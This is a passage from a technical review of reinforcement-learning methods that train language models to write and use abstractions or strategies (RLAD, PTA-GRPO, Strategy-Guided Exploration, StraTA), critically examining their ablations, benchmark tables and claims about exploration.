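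A second weakness is that the KL penalty doesn't hold the solver's unaided accuracy in place. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy without abstractions rose from 33.75 to 38.04 per cent during RLAD training. A model trained with DAPO, which earned reward for correct answers to bare problems, reached almost the same score, 37.92. RLAD's penalty has a weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. Even a strict penalty could allow a rise of this size, since the smallest KL divergence compatible with it is

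$$0.3804 \ln\frac{0.3804}{0.3375} + 0.6196 \ln\frac{0.6196}{0.6625} \approx 0.004$$

for a whole solution, which is tiny. The solver evidently learned some general skill that it could use without an abstraction. Qu and colleagues present this as a benefit of training with varied abstractions, and it may be one. But it also means that a solver can raise its reward on prompts with abstractions by getting better at mathematics in general, without making any use of the abstraction.

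### What the masking contributes

Qu and colleagues tested the bare prompts, the withheld reward (which they call reward masking) and the curriculum on AIME 2025. All scores below are percentages, measured with abstractions in the prompt.

| Curriculum | Bare prompts | Reward on bare prompts | Average over abstractions | Best abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | included | yes | 36.51 | 42.29 |
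| no | left out | – | 37.08 | 42.50 |
| no | included | no | 37.50 | 43.33 |
| yes | included | no | 42.45 | 48.33 |

Withholding the reward on bare prompts adds 0.99 points compared with giving it, and 0.42 compared with leaving bare prompts out. The order of the results fits the theory, since rewarding the solver for unaided answers gives the lowest score. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the table reports no repeated training runs. A second run could easily reverse a one-point difference. Qu and colleagues describe the masked bare prompts as critical for performance, which these figures don't support. In the earlier version, they called the masking only helpful.

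The curriculum adds 4.95 points, five times as much as masking. Masking might matter more with a curriculum, but no run uses the curriculum without masking.

The size of the curriculum's effect also complicates the comparison with DAPO. Without the curriculum, the best RLAD variant scores 37.50 with abstractions, slightly below the DAPO model's 37.92 without them. Qu and colleagues trained the DAPO model on the same prompts but don't say whether it also went from easy problems to medium ones. The study that inspired their curriculum found that a curriculum helped models that used no abstractions. If the DAPO model didn't have the curriculum, the order of the problems could account for all of RLAD's lead on this benchmark.

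No run freezes the generator after its warm start either, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on training the generator with reinforcement learning, and how much a solver could have gained from the o4-mini-style abstractions alone.

### The main results

The main comparison tests models on AIME 2025, on a held-out set of hard problems from the DeepScaleR collection, and on the easier AMC 2023 competition. Each model answered both without abstractions and with four per problem.

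| Benchmark | Model | No abstraction | Average of four | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | untrained | 33.75 | 36.25 | 40.00 |
| | DAPO | 37.92 | 34.90 | 39.79 |
| | RLAD | 38.04 | 42.45 | 48.33 |
| DeepScaleR Hard | untrained | 20.21 | 22.14 | 32.50 |
| | DAPO | 21.67 | 21.88 | 33.54 |
| | RLAD | 23.54 | 24.84 | 35.54 |
| AMC 2023 | untrained | 86.41 | 78.01 | 84.53 |
| | DAPO | 86.41 | 81.99 | 88.44 |
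| | RLAD | 87.25 | 88.35 | 91.72 |

The fairest comparison is between RLAD with abstractions and DAPO without them, because each model was trained to work that way. RLAD leads by 4.53 points on AIME 2025, 3.17 on DeepScaleR Hard and 1.94 on AMC 2023. This comparison doesn't account for the extra tokens RLAD uses to write the abstractions.

Abstractions often hurt models that hadn't trained with them. They lowered the DAPO model's score from 37.92 to 34.90 on AIME 2025, and the untrained model's from 86.41 to 78.01 on AMC 2023. The AMC result casts doubt on the reason for skipping the solver's warm start, which was that the base models already used abstractions well. One explanation is that a model that solves most problems alone has little to gain from abstractions, but bad ones can still mislead it. The table doesn't identify the generator that wrote the abstractions for the untrained and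 DAPO models, so the quality of the abstractions may also have contributed.

RLAD training removed this harm on AMC, where the solver scores 88.35 with abstractions and 87.25 without. But a solver that had only learned to ignore bad abstractions would have scored nearly as high. The AIME results are stronger evidence that the solver uses the abstractions, because they add 4.41 points to the same solver's score there.

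RLAD also scored 51.46 on AIME 2024, compared with 48.54 for the untrained model and 44.17 for DAPO. On HMMT 2025, it scored 23.75, compared with 22.50 for the untrained model and 23.13 for DAPO. The paper says in one place that these results were obtained with abstractions and in another that they were obtained without them.

The "best of four" column can't be fairly compared with an average. Picking the best abstraction requires knowing the correct answers, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. It also raises the score even when the abstractions do nothing. Suppose a solver succeeds half the time on a problem and makes four attempts with each of four useless abstractions. Its average is 50 per cent, but the best of the four groups will average about 75 per cent by chance. A fair comparison would use the best of four equal groups of attempts without abstractions, which the table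 doesn't include. The project page, *Training LLMs to Discover Abstractions for Solving Reasoning Problems*, instead describes the column as pass@16, which isn't comparable with an average either.

Qu and colleagues also state that RLAD improves on DAPO by an average of 44 per cent on AIME 2025, but no comparison between the two in their table gives a gain that large. The rise from DAPO's 37.92 to RLAD's 42.45 is a relative gain of 12 per cent. The gain is 22 per cent if DAPO has to use the abstractions, which lower its score. Even comparing RLAD's best of four with DAPO's lowest figure gives only 38 per cent. The closest figure, 43 per cent, comes from comparing RLAD's best of four with the untrained model's average without abstractions, rather than with DAPO.

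### One model or two

A single model that writes the abstraction and then uses it would take less compute to train and run than two models. Qu and colleagues tried this. They lightly fine-tuned one model on problems paired with abstractions and solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, and the model very quickly lost the ability to propose abstractions. They give no figures and don't identify the cause. The model may have already been able to solve many problems without an abstraction, so it lost little reward by dropping a step it had only just learned. Qu and colleagues think that more extensive training beforehand, or intervention during reinforcement learning, could fix the problem.

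The only outside test of RLAD in the work covered here is by Szot and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for Strategy-Guided Exploration on multi-turn coding problems. RLAD did worse than plain GRPO. Their version used one set of weights for both roles, left the strategy out of the solver's input 25 per cent of the time and kept RLAD's KL penalty weight of 0.001. They report that it trained slowly and suggest that the KL penalty may be why.

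So the baseline used a single model, an approach the RLAD paper had already found to fail. Szot and colleagues say that they used one model, but they don't mention a supervised warm start, a separate reward for the generator, or withholding reward when the strategy is missing. If attempts without a strategy did earn reward, the setup resembles the lowest-scoring variant in RLAD's ablation. The result is a reason to doubt that occasionally dropping the strategy and adding a KL penalty is enough to make a single model use strategies well, but it is weak evidence about RLAD with two models.

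A single network can fill both roles, though, as it does in Strategy-Guided Exploration. That method prompts its models for a strategy at every step, and they had already learned to follow instructions, so stating a strategy didn't depend on a brief fine-tuning stage.

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests both separate and shared weights for the two roles. In the basic version, one copy of a model writes high-level guidance and another carries it out. The trainer updates one copy at a time, so each learns while its partner stays fixed. RLAD also alternates, but ReMA trains both roles by online reinforcement learning and scores the guidance writer on the final answer to each attempt, whereas RLAD averages over several attempts. In a version for longer exchanges, both roles share weights and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of the input. The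 program calls the guidance role as a separate step, so the model can't skip straight to the solution, although it could still write useless guidance.

ReMA had the highest average score for each of the three base models tested. But Wan and colleagues saw the two roles reverse under some reward settings, so separate prompts or weights don't guarantee that each role keeps to its own job.

### Rewarding plans within a single model

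PTA-GRPO also uses a single model, but it rewards the plan directly. In *Plan Then Action*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first observe that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often writes poor plans, which can make its answers worse, while plans from OpenAI's stronger o1 model improve its answers. As with RLAD's untrained solver, adding a plan doesn't guarantee better answers.

In the first stage, a large language model summarises the worked reasoning for each of 10,000 problems into a short plan. The model being trained then learns to write the plan, the original reasoning and the answer in one pass. Because each plan summarises the reasoning after it, every example shows a solution that follows its plan. RLAD's warm start does not include such examples for the solver.

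In the second stage, the model writes m plans for a problem and z solutions under each plan. The success rate of plan i is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{z}\sum_{k=1}^{z} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{i,k} = y],$$

where ŷ is the model's answer and y the correct one. A softmax turns these rates into plan rewards that add up to 1, with a temperature τ that controls how strongly it favours the best plan:

$$r_{\text{plan}}(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

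Each solution then receives

$$R = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\, r_{\text{plan}} + r_{\text{format}},$$

where β is now the weight of the plan reward. The format reward checks the layout and discourages excessive length. The solutions that measure the plan also serve as the GRPO group, so the plan reward needs no extra sampling. RLAD's generator, by contrast, needs solver attempts just to score its abstractions.

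Suppose plan A leads to three correct solutions out of four and plan B leads to one out of four. With τ = 1 and β = 0.5, the plan reward adds 0.31 to the total reward of each solution under plan A and 0.19 to each under plan B. The average total, leaving out the format reward, is 0.75. A wrong solution falls 0.44 below this average under plan A and 0.56 below it under plan B, so a mistake in the reasoning still penalizes the better plan, but by less. The plan reward also applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, whereas StraTA assigns credit to the strategy and the actions separately.

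The softmax only compares plans for the same problem, so an easy problem can't make a poor plan look good. If all the plans do equally well, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about planning from that problem. RLAD's generator has a similar problem when its solver is too weak or too strong. The formula also doesn't require the reasoning to depend on the plan. When it doesn't, the plans' success rates differ only by chance, and the trainer rewards plans that succeeded more often by luck.

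Dou and colleagues report average accuracy on MATH 500, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME:

| Base model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | PTA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 15.79 | 36.63 | 36.98 | 40.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.23 | 54.81 | 55.04 | 58.46 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 74.21 | 78.59 | 76.85 | 79.10 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 82.17 | 83.08 | 83.31 | 85.01 |

All the trained models sampled the same number of solutions during reinforcement learning. The gain over GRPO is more than 3.6 points for the two weaker models but only 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Some of the gain may come from the first stage, since adding plans to the fine-tuning data raised the Qwen2.5 model's average from 45.03 to 47.43 before any reinforcement learning.

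The ablation, also on Qwen2.5, is more informative than RLAD's. Without the plan reward, the score falls from 58.46 to 54.56, about the same as GRPO's. Writing plans therefore barely improved on ordinary training unless the trainer also rewarded good plans. Without the supervised stage, the score falls to 46.33, so the plan reward didn't make up for skipping that stage.

The weight on the plan reward has to stay modest. The average score was 57.95 at a weight of 0.3, 58.46 at 0.5, 56.33 at 0.7 and 54.97 at 0.9, where nearly all the advantage over GRPO was gone. The headline score comes from the best of these four settings, as measured on the evaluation benchmarks themselves, so it probably overstates the method's benefit a little.

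Dou and colleagues also argue theoretically that a higher plan reward increases the mutual information between the model's answer and the correct one, given the question and the plan. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. But a mathematics question determines its correct answer, so once the question is given, there is no uncertainty to reduce and the mutual information is zero for every plan. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

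In *SAGE* (2026), the planner's reward is half a critic's score and half a check on format, so it doesn't depend on the solver's success. The critic is a model that grades each plan from 0 to 1. The solver sees the plan if the score is at least 0.3 and otherwise answers directly, which limits the harm from plans that the critic identifies as bad. Scoring plans this way takes little compute, and the planner gets no extra reward when the solver copies a leaked answer. But the critic may give a high score to a sensible-looking plan that this particular solver can't carry out. The rewards in RLAD and PTA-GRPO would reflect that failure because they come from the solver's results.

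## Using varied strategies to explore

Suppose a model has two approaches to a task. It picks a hopeless one 95 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent of the time it picks a workable one, which succeeds in half of its attempts. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{16} \approx 0.33.$$

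So two groups in three give GRPO no training signal. If the model picked the two approaches equally often, an attempt would succeed a quarter of the time, and the chance of at least one success in a group would be about 0.99. This improvement would come only from trying both approaches, since the model would be no better at carrying out either one.

A higher temperature moves the odds in this direction. Suppose a single token decides the approach and the 5 per cent applies at a temperature of 0.7. At 1.2, the workable approach's share rises to about 15 per cent, and the group's chance of a success to about 72 per cent. But sampling the whole output at 1.2 also causes more errors in the work that follows. If those errors cut the workable approach's success rate from a half to a tenth, the group's chance falls to about 22 per cent, lower than at the start.

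### How Strategy-Guided Exploration works

Szot and colleagues designed Strategy-Guided Exploration to vary the approach without making its execution sloppier. The model writes a strategy before every action. It samples the strategy at a temperature of 1.2 and everything else at 0.7, or at 1.0 and 0.6 in one of the four test environments. During training, it also sometimes sees strategies from its earlier attempts at the same task, which Szot and colleagues call strategy reflection. A training update goes as follows:

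1. The trainer picks tasks and starts a group of parallel attempts at each, 16 in the coding environment.
2. With probability 0.25, the program adds the strategies from a stored failed attempt to the prompt. If it doesn't, then with probability 0.1 (0.5 in AppWorld) it adds those from a successful one.
3. The model writes a strategy at the higher temperature.
4. The model writes any further reasoning and the action at the lower temperature. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the process repeats until the episode ends.
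5. The program stores the attempt's strategies in one of two buffers, for successes or for failures. Each buffer holds 32 entries and discards the oldest first.
6. The trainer makes an ordinary GRPO update.

The program considers showing a successful strategy only after deciding not to show a failed one, so the actual share of strategies written after seeing a successful one is 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5 per cent. In AppWorld it is 37.5 per cent. In a coding group of 16, about four attempts would receive a failed strategy, one would receive a successful strategy, and eleven would receive neither.

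The method counts two different instructions as reflection on failure. In coding tasks, the model is told to criticise the failed strategy and write a better one, and the prompt can include the output of the failed tests. In phone tasks, the model only has to write a strategy different from the failed sequence, and the new strategy doesn't have to fix the old one.

The buffer holds no successful strategies for a task until the model first solves it, so they can't help with that first success. Szot and colleagues find that these strategies make learning more efficient and help the model keep several ways of solving the same task. The strategies work somewhat like the hints of Chen and colleagues, except that the model found the strategies itself.

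A printed example shows that reflection can help even when the criticism is confused. Alice and Bob stand in two buildings in a row, and each can move only to a taller building further right. The task is to find the leftmost building where they can meet. The failed strategy checked only buildings that were to the right of both people and taller than both of their buildings, so it missed the case where Alice can walk to Bob. In its criticism, the model wrote that this condition was necessary but not sufficient. In fact it is sufficient but not necessary, since they can meet in any such building but may also be able to meet in Bob's. The criticism also included a case with no building to Bob's right, which does expose the mistake. According to Szot and colleagues, the new strategy addressed it.

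The training update has to use the same temperatures as the sampling. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it, and here it stops reinforcing a change once the ratio of the two moves more than 20 per cent from 1. In the earlier example, the token that selects the workable approach has a probability of 0.15 at a temperature of 1.2 and 0.05 at 0.7. Comparing these two numbers would show a threefold fall before any training. Szot and colleagues avoid this by applying the strategy temperature to strategy tokens and the lower temperature to the rest, both when sampling and when updating. They also adopt DAPO's changes to GRPO, except its looser upper limit on increases. RLAD kept that looser limit, but Szot and colleagues found it harmful across their environments.

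At test time there is no reflection, so whatever the model learns from attempts with an old strategy in the prompt has to carry over to prompts without one. The group average also mixes attempts with and without an old strategy. An attempt that succeeds with a winning strategy in its prompt gets the same reward as one that succeeds unaided, although it was probably easier.

### Results in four environments

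In the coding environment, the model attempts hard programming problems and can revise its program once after seeing which tests failed. In AndroidWorld, the agent operates phone apps from screenshots. In Language Rearrangement (LangR), it uses text to direct a simulated household robot in tasks such as putting all the apples in the fridge. AppWorld is the set of simulated apps described earlier. The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks completed in a single attempt, with standard errors over three training runs.

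| Environment | Model | Training tasks | Test tasks | Untrained | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3-4B | 606 | 228 | 13.5 | 22.0 ± 0.3 | 29.2 ± 0.7 |
| AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26 | 30 | 16.7 | 21.9 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.3 |
| LangR | Qwen3-4B | standard set | 100 | 42.6 | 46.0 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.6 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 57 | 47.8 | 49.3 ± 5.0 | 66.6 ± 2.9 |

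All the baselines also wrote a strategy before acting, so these gains come from the mixed temperatures and the reflection, not from the strategy prompt alone. The gains are large compared with the differences between runs, but the standard errors don't account for the small number of tasks. The 14.8-point gain on AndroidWorld amounts to between four and five tasks out of 30. Some test tasks also closely resemble training tasks. For example, both sets include a version of deleting multiple expenses. But the camera and clock apps appear only in the test set.

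The untrained model solved 69 per cent of the 606 coding problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. In a single attempt, the best baseline averaged 64 per cent and Strategy-Guided Exploration averaged 73 per cent. A model can average 73 per cent only if it can solve at least that share of the problems some of the time. So the model trained with Strategy-Guided Exploration learned to solve at least 4 percentage points more of the problems, or about 24 more, than the untrained model had solved in all its attempts.

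Two of the baselines reward exploration directly. One adds each token's entropy to that token's advantage. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The other, random network distillation, gives failed attempts a bonus for unfamiliar outputs. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network, and the small network's prediction error measures how unfamiliar an output is. Both methods made the model's tokens more varied during training, but neither enabled it to find more than the untrained model could. The fourth baseline was the single-model version of RLAD described earlier.

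### Which parts matter

For their ablations, Szot and colleagues kept only the 144 coding problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all of 256 attempts. They trained the larger Qwen3-8B on these problems, and it may have been able to solve some of them before training. Sampling only at temperature 0.7 or only at 1.2 gave worse results than mixing the two. Removing reflection on failures hurt performance more than removing reflection on successes. This fits the method, since the model has only failures to reflect on until it solves a problem.

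Before any training, the mixed temperatures lowered the model's success rate on a single attempt but raised pass@16. That tradeoff suits GRPO, but a user who wants one answer would be better off with the ordinary setting.

The method also needs a capable model. At 600 million parameters, success stayed close to zero with or without it, but at 4 and 8 billion parameters the method helped. A small model may be unable to produce a workable strategy, or to carry one out. These size comparisons had only one run each.

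Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, provide independent support for separate temperatures. They had Qwen3-4B propose four approaches to a programming problem in one call, then write a solution based on each one in a separate call. In their method GROOT, the model draws a tree of possible decisions and picks different paths through it. In the other method, which adapts verbalized sampling, the model lists approaches with estimated probabilities. They tested both methods on 1,833 problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts.

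Raising the temperature of the planning call from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of problems solved from 146 to 169 with GROOT and from 143 to 162 with the list. Raising the temperature of the solutions helped only up to 1.0, and at 2.0 the number solved fell to 141 for both methods. Four ordinary samples solved at most 64 problems, at a temperature of 1.5. Most of the advantage over ordinary sampling was therefore present even when the planning temperature was close to zero. It seems to come from the model writing several approaches together, where it can see the ones it has already listed. Strategy-Guided Exploration samples its parallel strategies independently and shows the model an earlier strategy only during reflection.

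Gurung and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions. On hard problems from two other benchmarks, pass@64 was 15.5 per cent with GROOT and 17.5 per cent with the list, compared with 7.9 per cent with 64 ordinary samples per problem at a temperature of 1.5. Training only on incorrect solutions from the varied approaches gave 12.8 and 14.8 per cent respectively. The model apparently learned something from the range of approaches even when none of the solutions worked.

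It is less clear whether the benefit lasts. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen models that had trained on varied approaches still led, scoring 18.0 and 16.0 per cent against 10.9 per cent for four ordinary samples. The Nemotron models trained on varied approaches learned faster, but their final scores were 31.0 and 33.6 per cent against 33.3 per cent. An early advantage may therefore shorten training without changing the final score.

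*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature without any written strategy. It samples some attempts in each group entirely at a low temperature and the rest entirely at a high one. The difference in average reward between the two sets estimates whether the extra randomness helped on that task. The trainer updates the model only on the high-temperature attempts and gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities depend strongly on the temperature. The method raised success by 6.3 per cent on ALFWorld and 4.9 per cent on WebShop, an online shopping environment, compared with strong baselines. Lin and colleagues use the model's own probabilities to identify the tokens that matter, whereas Szot and colleagues decide in advance which tokens should vary.

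### Whether training can exceed the base model

The coding result is of interest largely because of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, success in one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, kept falling. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model find its existing solutions more often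 but lose some of the rarer ones.

They also argue that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning, because it assigns that reasoning a fairly high probability per token. This argument is weaker, because it rests on two competition problems with 16 solutions from each model, and because a small difference per token adds up over a long solution. If every token is 1 per cent less likely under the base model, a solution of 10,000 tokens is about e¹⁰⁰ times less likely. The base model might reach the same answer by other routes, but the probability per token can't show whether it does.

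Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked which questions models could solve when allowed up to thousands of attempts at each. One heavily trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model did solve. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, an earlier version of that model succeeded 28 per cent of the time in one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40 per cent and the trained model 30 per cent. Every model they tested lost more questions than it gained, though the difference was slight for the larger ones.

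Later work has found ways past the ceiling, some with outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to the groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they selected ten problems that the model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts, and ten that were just too hard for it to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems and then ran GRPO. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. This supports the view that the lack of a first success holds training back, but here a teacher supplied the missing ideas.

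Interaction with tools may be enough for reinforcement learning to expand what an agent can do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and gave it up to 64 attempts of five searches each. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that it couldn't solve before training and failed one that it could. On 100 mathematics problems without the tool, it gained three and lost three. Zhai and colleagues call the first result a substantial expansion, but the evidence is thin, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

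Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a more consistent advantage in four interactive environments, but it shrank when agents had few turns, and on some tasks the trained agent fell behind. Given the same situation, the trained agent chose the better next action in only 46.8 per cent of coding states and 42.8 per cent of states in a grid game. After Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3 and 65.7 per cent. The agent had mainly learned to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

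In the multi-turn experiments of Szot and colleagues, the GRPO baseline brought success in one attempt closer to the base model's ceiling but didn't exceed it in any environment. The difference from Zhai and colleagues' results may partly reflect how high each study set the ceiling. Szot and colleagues kept doubling the number of attempts until the base model stopped solving new tasks, whereas Zhai and colleagues stopped at 64.

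With Strategy-Guided Exploration, the single-attempt success rate passed the ceiling in two of the four environments, coding and LangR, by a relative 11 per cent on average. It stayed below the ceiling in AndroidWorld and AppWorld, where the evidence for new abilities is that the trained model solved more tasks than the base model when both had many attempts. That comparison is fair, but these environments had only 26 and 36 training tasks, so the result could depend on one or two of them. All of the ceilings refer to the training tasks. Better scores on unseen tasks show that the training generalises, but they could come from solving familiar kinds of task more reliably rather than from new abilities.

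The coding result is the strongest of the four. A problem that the base model fails 2,048 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 0.15 per cent, so "unsolvable" only means that success is very rare. But training didn't succeed simply by trying far more often. At 1,024 attempts per update, 1,000 updates give each of the 606 problems about 1,700 attempts, fewer than the base model's 2,048. Some of the new solutions may also have been possible for the base model with better sampling, since mixed temperatures raise its pass@16 and reflection lets it build on earlier failures. The result doesn't contradict the finding of Yue and colleagues about ordinary training, but it shows that ordinary sampling doesn't set a limit on what the model can learn.

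### What makes two strategies different

Szot and colleagues illustrate the variety with two strategies for one coding problem, but the pair doesn't meet their standard that different strategies should lead to different actions. The problem asks for the median number of distinct elements across all contiguous stretches of a list. For example, the list 1, 2, 3 has six such stretches, with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 distinct elements. The caption describes one strategy as building a histogram by enumeration and the other as using binary search and a sliding window.

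Both printed strategies use binary search and a sliding window. In each, the program guesses a number k, counts the stretches with at most k distinct elements by moving a window along the list, and adjusts the guess until it finds the median. The first strategy mentions a frequency map, but only to track the elements inside the window. The two differ in headings and level of detail, but a programmer could write the same code from either. The figure may contain the wrong text. As printed, the pair shows the superficial variety that the method is supposed to avoid.

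One could instead define the difference between strategies by how they were produced. In GROOT, the model draws a tree of decisions it marks as important, and any two approaches must diverge at one of them, whereas the entries in a list don't have to differ. But the model can still mark a trivial choice as important. StraTA compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of the strategies' text.

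Szot and colleagues also measure exploration quantitatively by counting, for each coding problem, the distinct sets of tests that the model's programs fail during training. This measure doesn't depend on the text, so two programs with different variable names but the same behaviour count as one outcome. Strategy-Guided Exploration reached more outcomes than GRPO, and reached them faster. This is better evidence of real exploration than the printed pair.

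However, the count can misrepresent how many approaches a method tries. Two different algorithms that pass every test count as one outcome, and two typing mistakes in the same algorithm can count as two. A method that writes buggier programs could therefore score higher without trying more approaches. Szot and colleagues' success rates make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but separating approaches from bugs would require grouping the programs by algorithm.

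Trying more distinct options does not always improve an agent's search either. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language model agents take noisy measurements of candidates and then pick one. With reasoning turned on, they tried between 3.7 and 7.1 more distinct candidates per run and repeated fewer measurements. Their final picks got worse, mainly because the best candidate they had found was worse. The experiment only switched reasoning on in existing models, so it provides little evidence about the effects of training.

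### When reasoning narrows the choice of action

If reasoning first can make exploration broader, it is surprising that Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, report the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld and WebShop, and found that reasoning before each action made the actions less varied. They call this *exploration contraction*. Their measure is action entropy, the average uncertainty over the k tokens of an action:

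$$H_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, a^{(<j)})\big).$$

Here s is the model's full context before it acts, including any reasoning, and a^{(<j)} is the part of the action already written. On ALFWorld, this entropy was generally lower with reasoning than without it throughout training.

Their remedy, Act-before-Reasoning, has two stages. In the first, the model writes an action and then justifies it, so the reasoning can't influence that action. The trainer also raises the temperature at the tokens where actions branch, such as the choice between "go" and "pick". The second stage restores the usual order, because Zhang and Zhang want the final agent to reason before it acts.

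| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73 | 57 | 78 | 65 |
| GRPO, high temperature throughout | 75 | 56 | 80 | 63 |
| Act-before-Reasoning | 83 | 64 | 86 | 69 |

These are success rates in per cent. The paper gives a 13.7 per cent improvement next to the score of 86, but that figure is the smaller model's relative gain, from 73 to 83. The larger model's relative gain is about 10 per cent. Removing the extra temperature reduced the smaller model's ALFWorld score only from 83 to 81, so most of the gain came from the order of writing. Raising the temperature for the whole output barely helped, as in Szot and colleagues' ablation.

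In a separate comparison, a simpler method, GRPO with no reasoning at all, did about as well. It scored 83.6 and 62.8 with the smaller model and 86.8 and 72.9 with the larger one, matching or beating the two-stage method everywhere except on WebShop with the smaller model, where it was about one point behind. The baseline scores differ slightly between the two comparisons, so small gaps mean little, but there is little reason to bring the reasoning back, at least on these benchmarks. With PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic, however, the smaller model did worse on both benchmarks without reasoning.

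The entropy result can be reconciled with Strategy-Guided Exploration, because action entropy measures variety after the model has finished reasoning. Let O be the observation, Y the reasoning and A the action. For an agent that reasons first, the total uncertainty about its action is

$$H(A \mid O) = H(A \mid O, Y) + I(A; Y \mid O),$$

where the last term is the mutual information between reasoning and action. Suppose an agent chooses equally often among four plans, each of which leads to a different action. Once it has written the plan, its action is certain, so the first term is zero, yet its actions vary by 2 bits overall. Another agent acts directly, taking one action 85 per cent of the time and three others 5 per cent each. Its entropy is about 0.85 bits. By Zhang and Zhang's measure the second agent explores more, but the first spreads its attempts much more evenly.

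Strategy-Guided Exploration aims for low entropy after the strategy, since the action is supposed to follow from the strategy. Exploration then depends on whether different strategies lead to different actions. Zhang and Zhang believe that varied reasoning often ends in the same action, and if so, both terms are small and exploration really has narrowed. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't report a test of it, which would require sampling many pieces of reasoning for the same observation and counting the distinct actions that follow.

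Other results confirm that uncertainty over tokens does not reliably indicate how varied the outcomes are. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became more uncertain about their tokens while their final answers became less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. In Szot and colleagues' experiments, the entropy bonus made tokens more varied but did not get past the ceiling.

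Entropy doesn't fully explain why agents trained without reasoning succeeded more often under GRPO. Small models may reason badly, or the reward may be harder to assign when most tokens are reasoning. The kind of action may also matter. In ALFWorld, an action is a short command such as going to a drawer, so varying the first few tokens changes what happens. In coding, an action is a whole program, and varying its tokens mostly produces other versions of the same program.

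This would suggest writing strategies for complicated actions and acting directly when the actions are simple. LangR doesn't fit that rule well, because its actions are simple household commands and Strategy-Guided Exploration still beat GRPO there by 14.8 points. But the GRPO agent also had to write a strategy first. Szot and colleagues didn't train an agent that acts without reasoning, the strongest competitor in Zhang and Zhang's experiments.

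## One strategy for a whole episode

In Strategy-Guided Exploration, the agent writes a new strategy before every action. In StraTA, which Xue and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML conference, the agent writes one strategy before it does anything else, and the program puts the same text in the prompt for every later decision. If s₁ is the initial state and s_t the state at step t, the model draws a strategy z and then its actions as

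$$z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_1), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z, s_t).$$

The same network writes the strategy and then acts on it. The strategy stays fixed and can coordinate the whole episode, but it can contain only what the model knew or guessed at the start.

In ALFWorld, the agent has little information at the start, because the initial state lists the furniture in a room but not what is on or in it. The prompt asks for a strategy concrete enough to follow strictly, yet practical given the information available. In one example, the task is to put a tissue box on a side table. The strategy is to explore the room, find out where the box might be and work out how to get it to the side table, which adds almost nothing to the task description. In a shopping example, the strategy is to start with a generic search and refine it later, but the agent put nearly the whole specification into its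 first search and bought the first result. Xue and colleagues picked the examples at random from their evaluation runs, so the examples may be fairly typical, although there are only three.

### Comparing strategies and comparing actions

For each task, the model writes four strategies and makes eight attempts under each, 32 in all. Let R(τ_{i,j}) be the outcome reward of attempt j under strategy i. Every action in the attempt receives this reward, and the strategy receives the average reward of the best half of its attempts:

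$$R(a_t^{i,j}) = R(\tau_{i,j}), \qquad R(z_i) = \text{mean}\big(\text{best half of } R(\tau_{i,1}),\dots,R(\tau_{i,8})\big).$$

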